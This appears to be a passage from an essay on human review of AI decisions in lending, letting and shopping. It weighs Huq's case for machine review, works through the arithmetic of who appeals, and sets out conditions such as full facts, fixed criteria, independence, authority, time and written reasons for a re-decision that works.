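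Here the argument succeeds, because any fault lies in data the reviewer can't see. A short explanation such as "device linked to earlier fraud" would tell her what to ask about, but she still couldn't check whether the device was the customer's. There may be good reasons to keep the details from him, since a fraudster who knew them, or who could query the system repeatedly, would learn how to avoid the next flag. Those reasons don't apply to the reviewer. The bank could require the outside company to let a trained investigator see the data, and Stewart suggests that in high-risk areas licensed representatives could examine a system on behalf of the people affected.

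A man whose AI agent chose a kettle for him hardly needs a reviewer or an explanation, because he can usually return the kettle. But he'll return it only if he can see that the choice was bad. A list of the kettles the agent compared would help him more than its reasons for choosing, because he could use the list to decide for himself.

The last case is the sole trader again, but this time agents pass her over thousands of times. Suppose they buy 50,000 kettles in a year. Her kettle met the buyer's instructions in 5,000 of those purchases, and the agents bought it 20 times. No reviewer can sensibly re-decide the other 4,980 purchases, since most of the buyers are content and own the kettles. An explanation of any single purchase, such as that brand A had more reviews, could be true and look reasonable. The pattern appears only when all the purchases are looked at together, and even then it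 doesn't show unfairness, because her kettle may be worse.

To find out, the agents' provider could repeat a sample of the requests with her kettle in different positions, or with the number of reviews hidden. If the cause turned out to be that the agents ignore any product with fewer than 500 reviews, a person at the provider could reconsider that rule. This human re-decision about how the system works would matter far more to her than a second look at one sale, but nobody owes it to her. *The Right to Contest AI* is about a right for individuals, and each lost sale is too small to support one. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. It focuses mainly on groups that often represent marginalised communities, but small sellers who lose business to the same rule have a comparable problem.

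### A machine as the reviewer

All this assumes that a person should make the second decision. Huq thinks that a person will often make things worse. He finds that predictive tools usually make fewer mistakes than humans at tasks both can do, and he cites several studies in which probation officers made the system less accurate overall by overriding risk scores. He also points to criminal sentencing. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Huq concludes that people might be better off with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates this as a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

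He considers the reply that people could review only the refusals that someone appeals, but answers that undeserving people will appeal too. For every Catherine Taylor, there may be an "Elizabeth Taylor" whom the system correctly refused but who persuades the reviewer to reverse the decision. Wealthy and well-informed people may also be more likely to appeal than people who were wronged.

How much this matters depends on who appeals. In the earlier invented example, a system refuses 10,000 people, 800 of them wrongly, and the reviewer reverses 70% of the wrong refusals she sees and 10% of the right ones. Let $a$ be the share of wrongly refused people who appeal and $b$ the share of rightly refused people who do. The review then reduces the number of errors by

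$$0.7 \times 800a - 0.1 \times 9{,}200b = 560a - 920b$$

If 5% of the first group and 1% of the second appeal, there are about 19 fewer errors. If 5% of both appeal, there are 18 more. The review does more good than harm only if the wrongly refused are at least 1.64 times as likely to appeal as the rightly refused. (This counts both kinds of error as equally bad, which the tenant and the landlord might each dispute.)

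So Huq's worry is real, but the arithmetic also suggests a remedy, which is to raise $a$ relative to $b$ by helping wrongly refused people recognise the mistake. A copy of the recorded facts does this well, because a person who finds a false entry has a reason to appeal that someone with an accurate record lacks. A faithful explanation would also help, but a false one could lower $a$ relative to $b$.

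Huq's evidence also applies poorly to the letting firm. He is writing about tools that learned from large numbers of past cases to predict one measurable thing, such as reoffending. He excludes decisions that lack enough historical data or have an ethical element. The firm's language model didn't learn from the firm's past tenants, and its instruction to accept or refuse doesn't specify what to predict. Nobody has shown that it outperforms the firm's staff. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object more broadly to the argument that machines should take over because people judge badly. They say it leaves out the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. Their objection seems right for a parole hearing, but it is less clear that it applies to checking whether two bank transfers add up to two months' rent.

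For tasks like adding up the transfers, a second model could be a good reviewer. The firm could give it the tenant's file and written criteria, but not the first model's verdict. It could review all 10,000 refusals this way in an afternoon, including those of people who never appeal, which human reviewers can't do. Freiesleben and colleagues give a reason to take disagreement between models seriously. If the evidence supports two models equally well and they give the same person opposite answers, the firm has no good ground for preferring the answer that hurts that person.

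Agreement between the models would be less informative, because capable models seem to judge such cases similarly and may make the same mistakes. Huq also proposes using machines to explain decisions, citing LIME, but LIME's output depends on choices that someone has to make and defend.

Dividing the work between models and people looks more promising than replacing the human reviewer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe systems that output a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed probability that the set includes the right one. The system decides when the set has only one answer, and a person chooses when it has more. For certain tasks, people who chose from such sets were more accurate. A firm could similarly send a member of staff every file on which two models disagree. It would still have to offer the tenant a human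 reviewer when both models rejected her, because she has a legal right to human intervention and a second model can't be held accountable for the result.

### Conditions for a re-decision that works

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who oversees a system is effective only if she has the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over her own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. They argue that the first three also make her morally responsible for the result. Her knowledge needn't be perfect, and they treat explanations of the system as one possible aid to it. They were thinking mainly of people who supervise systems, but the same requirements apply to a reviewer who has only the tenant's file and no explanation of the model's refusal.

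The reviewer first needs the complete facts. That means the original documents rather than the model's summary, everything the system used from other sources, and whatever the tenant wants to add. If the firm can't show her some of the data, as with the fraud flag, it should either send the case to somebody who can see it or stop relying on that data.

She also needs criteria written before the case arose. "No more than one late month in the past year, unless since paid" is a rule she can apply and the tenant can argue about. Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest by whether their details are set in advance or left to later interpretation, and by whether they concern the procedure or the substance of the decision. The firm should fix the procedure in advance, with a deadline and a named contact, but leave some room in the substance for unforeseen circumstances, which are the main reason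 to involve a person.

The reviewer has to be independent of both the model and the manager. She should read the file before she sees the model's reasoning. She shouldn't be the person who chose the model, and her bonus shouldn't depend on how few refusals get reversed. Outsiders can't easily check whether a reviewer has the good intentions that Sterz and colleagues require, but a firm can at least avoid giving her a financial incentive to uphold refusals.

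Authority means that the tenant gets the flat if the reviewer says so, without a second signature from somebody who hasn't read the file. For a letting firm, it also requires holding the flat for a day or two during the review. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person make a difference. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with its crash than people who had a meaningful choice. A reviewer who can only confirm refusals is likely to feel the same, and it would be unfair to blame her for them.

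Time is the condition firms will be most tempted to cut. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to have a generative tool draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and evidence. The plan aimed to cut the process from three hours to five minutes, with a human referee reviewing every draft. Five minutes may be enough to read a draft but is hardly enough to read the transcript behind it. A referee who agrees only has to sign, while one who disagrees has to revise the document and trigger an investigation into the discrepancy. The investigation is a good idea, but the firm or agency should take on the extra work it creates, because otherwise tired referees will learn to agree with the drafts.

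The reviewer should then write down her reasons, including how she assessed the tenant's new evidence. If she upholds the refusal, the tenant has an explanation to take to a regulator or a court, though only of the second decision. Writing down the reasons also slows the reviewer a little. If she can't state a reason under the firm's own criteria, she should reverse the decision.

Finally, the firm needs to record what each review changed and why, and pass that record to whoever maintains the system. If a decision was reversed because of a new document, the application form needs improving. If the model misread a statement, the model needs work, and if the criteria were too harsh, they need to change. Suppose three reversals in a month concern rent that arrived late because a landlord changed banks. The firm can search its earlier refusals for a missed month followed by a double payment,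 have somebody read those files, and write to the people it wrongly refused, including those who never asked for a review.
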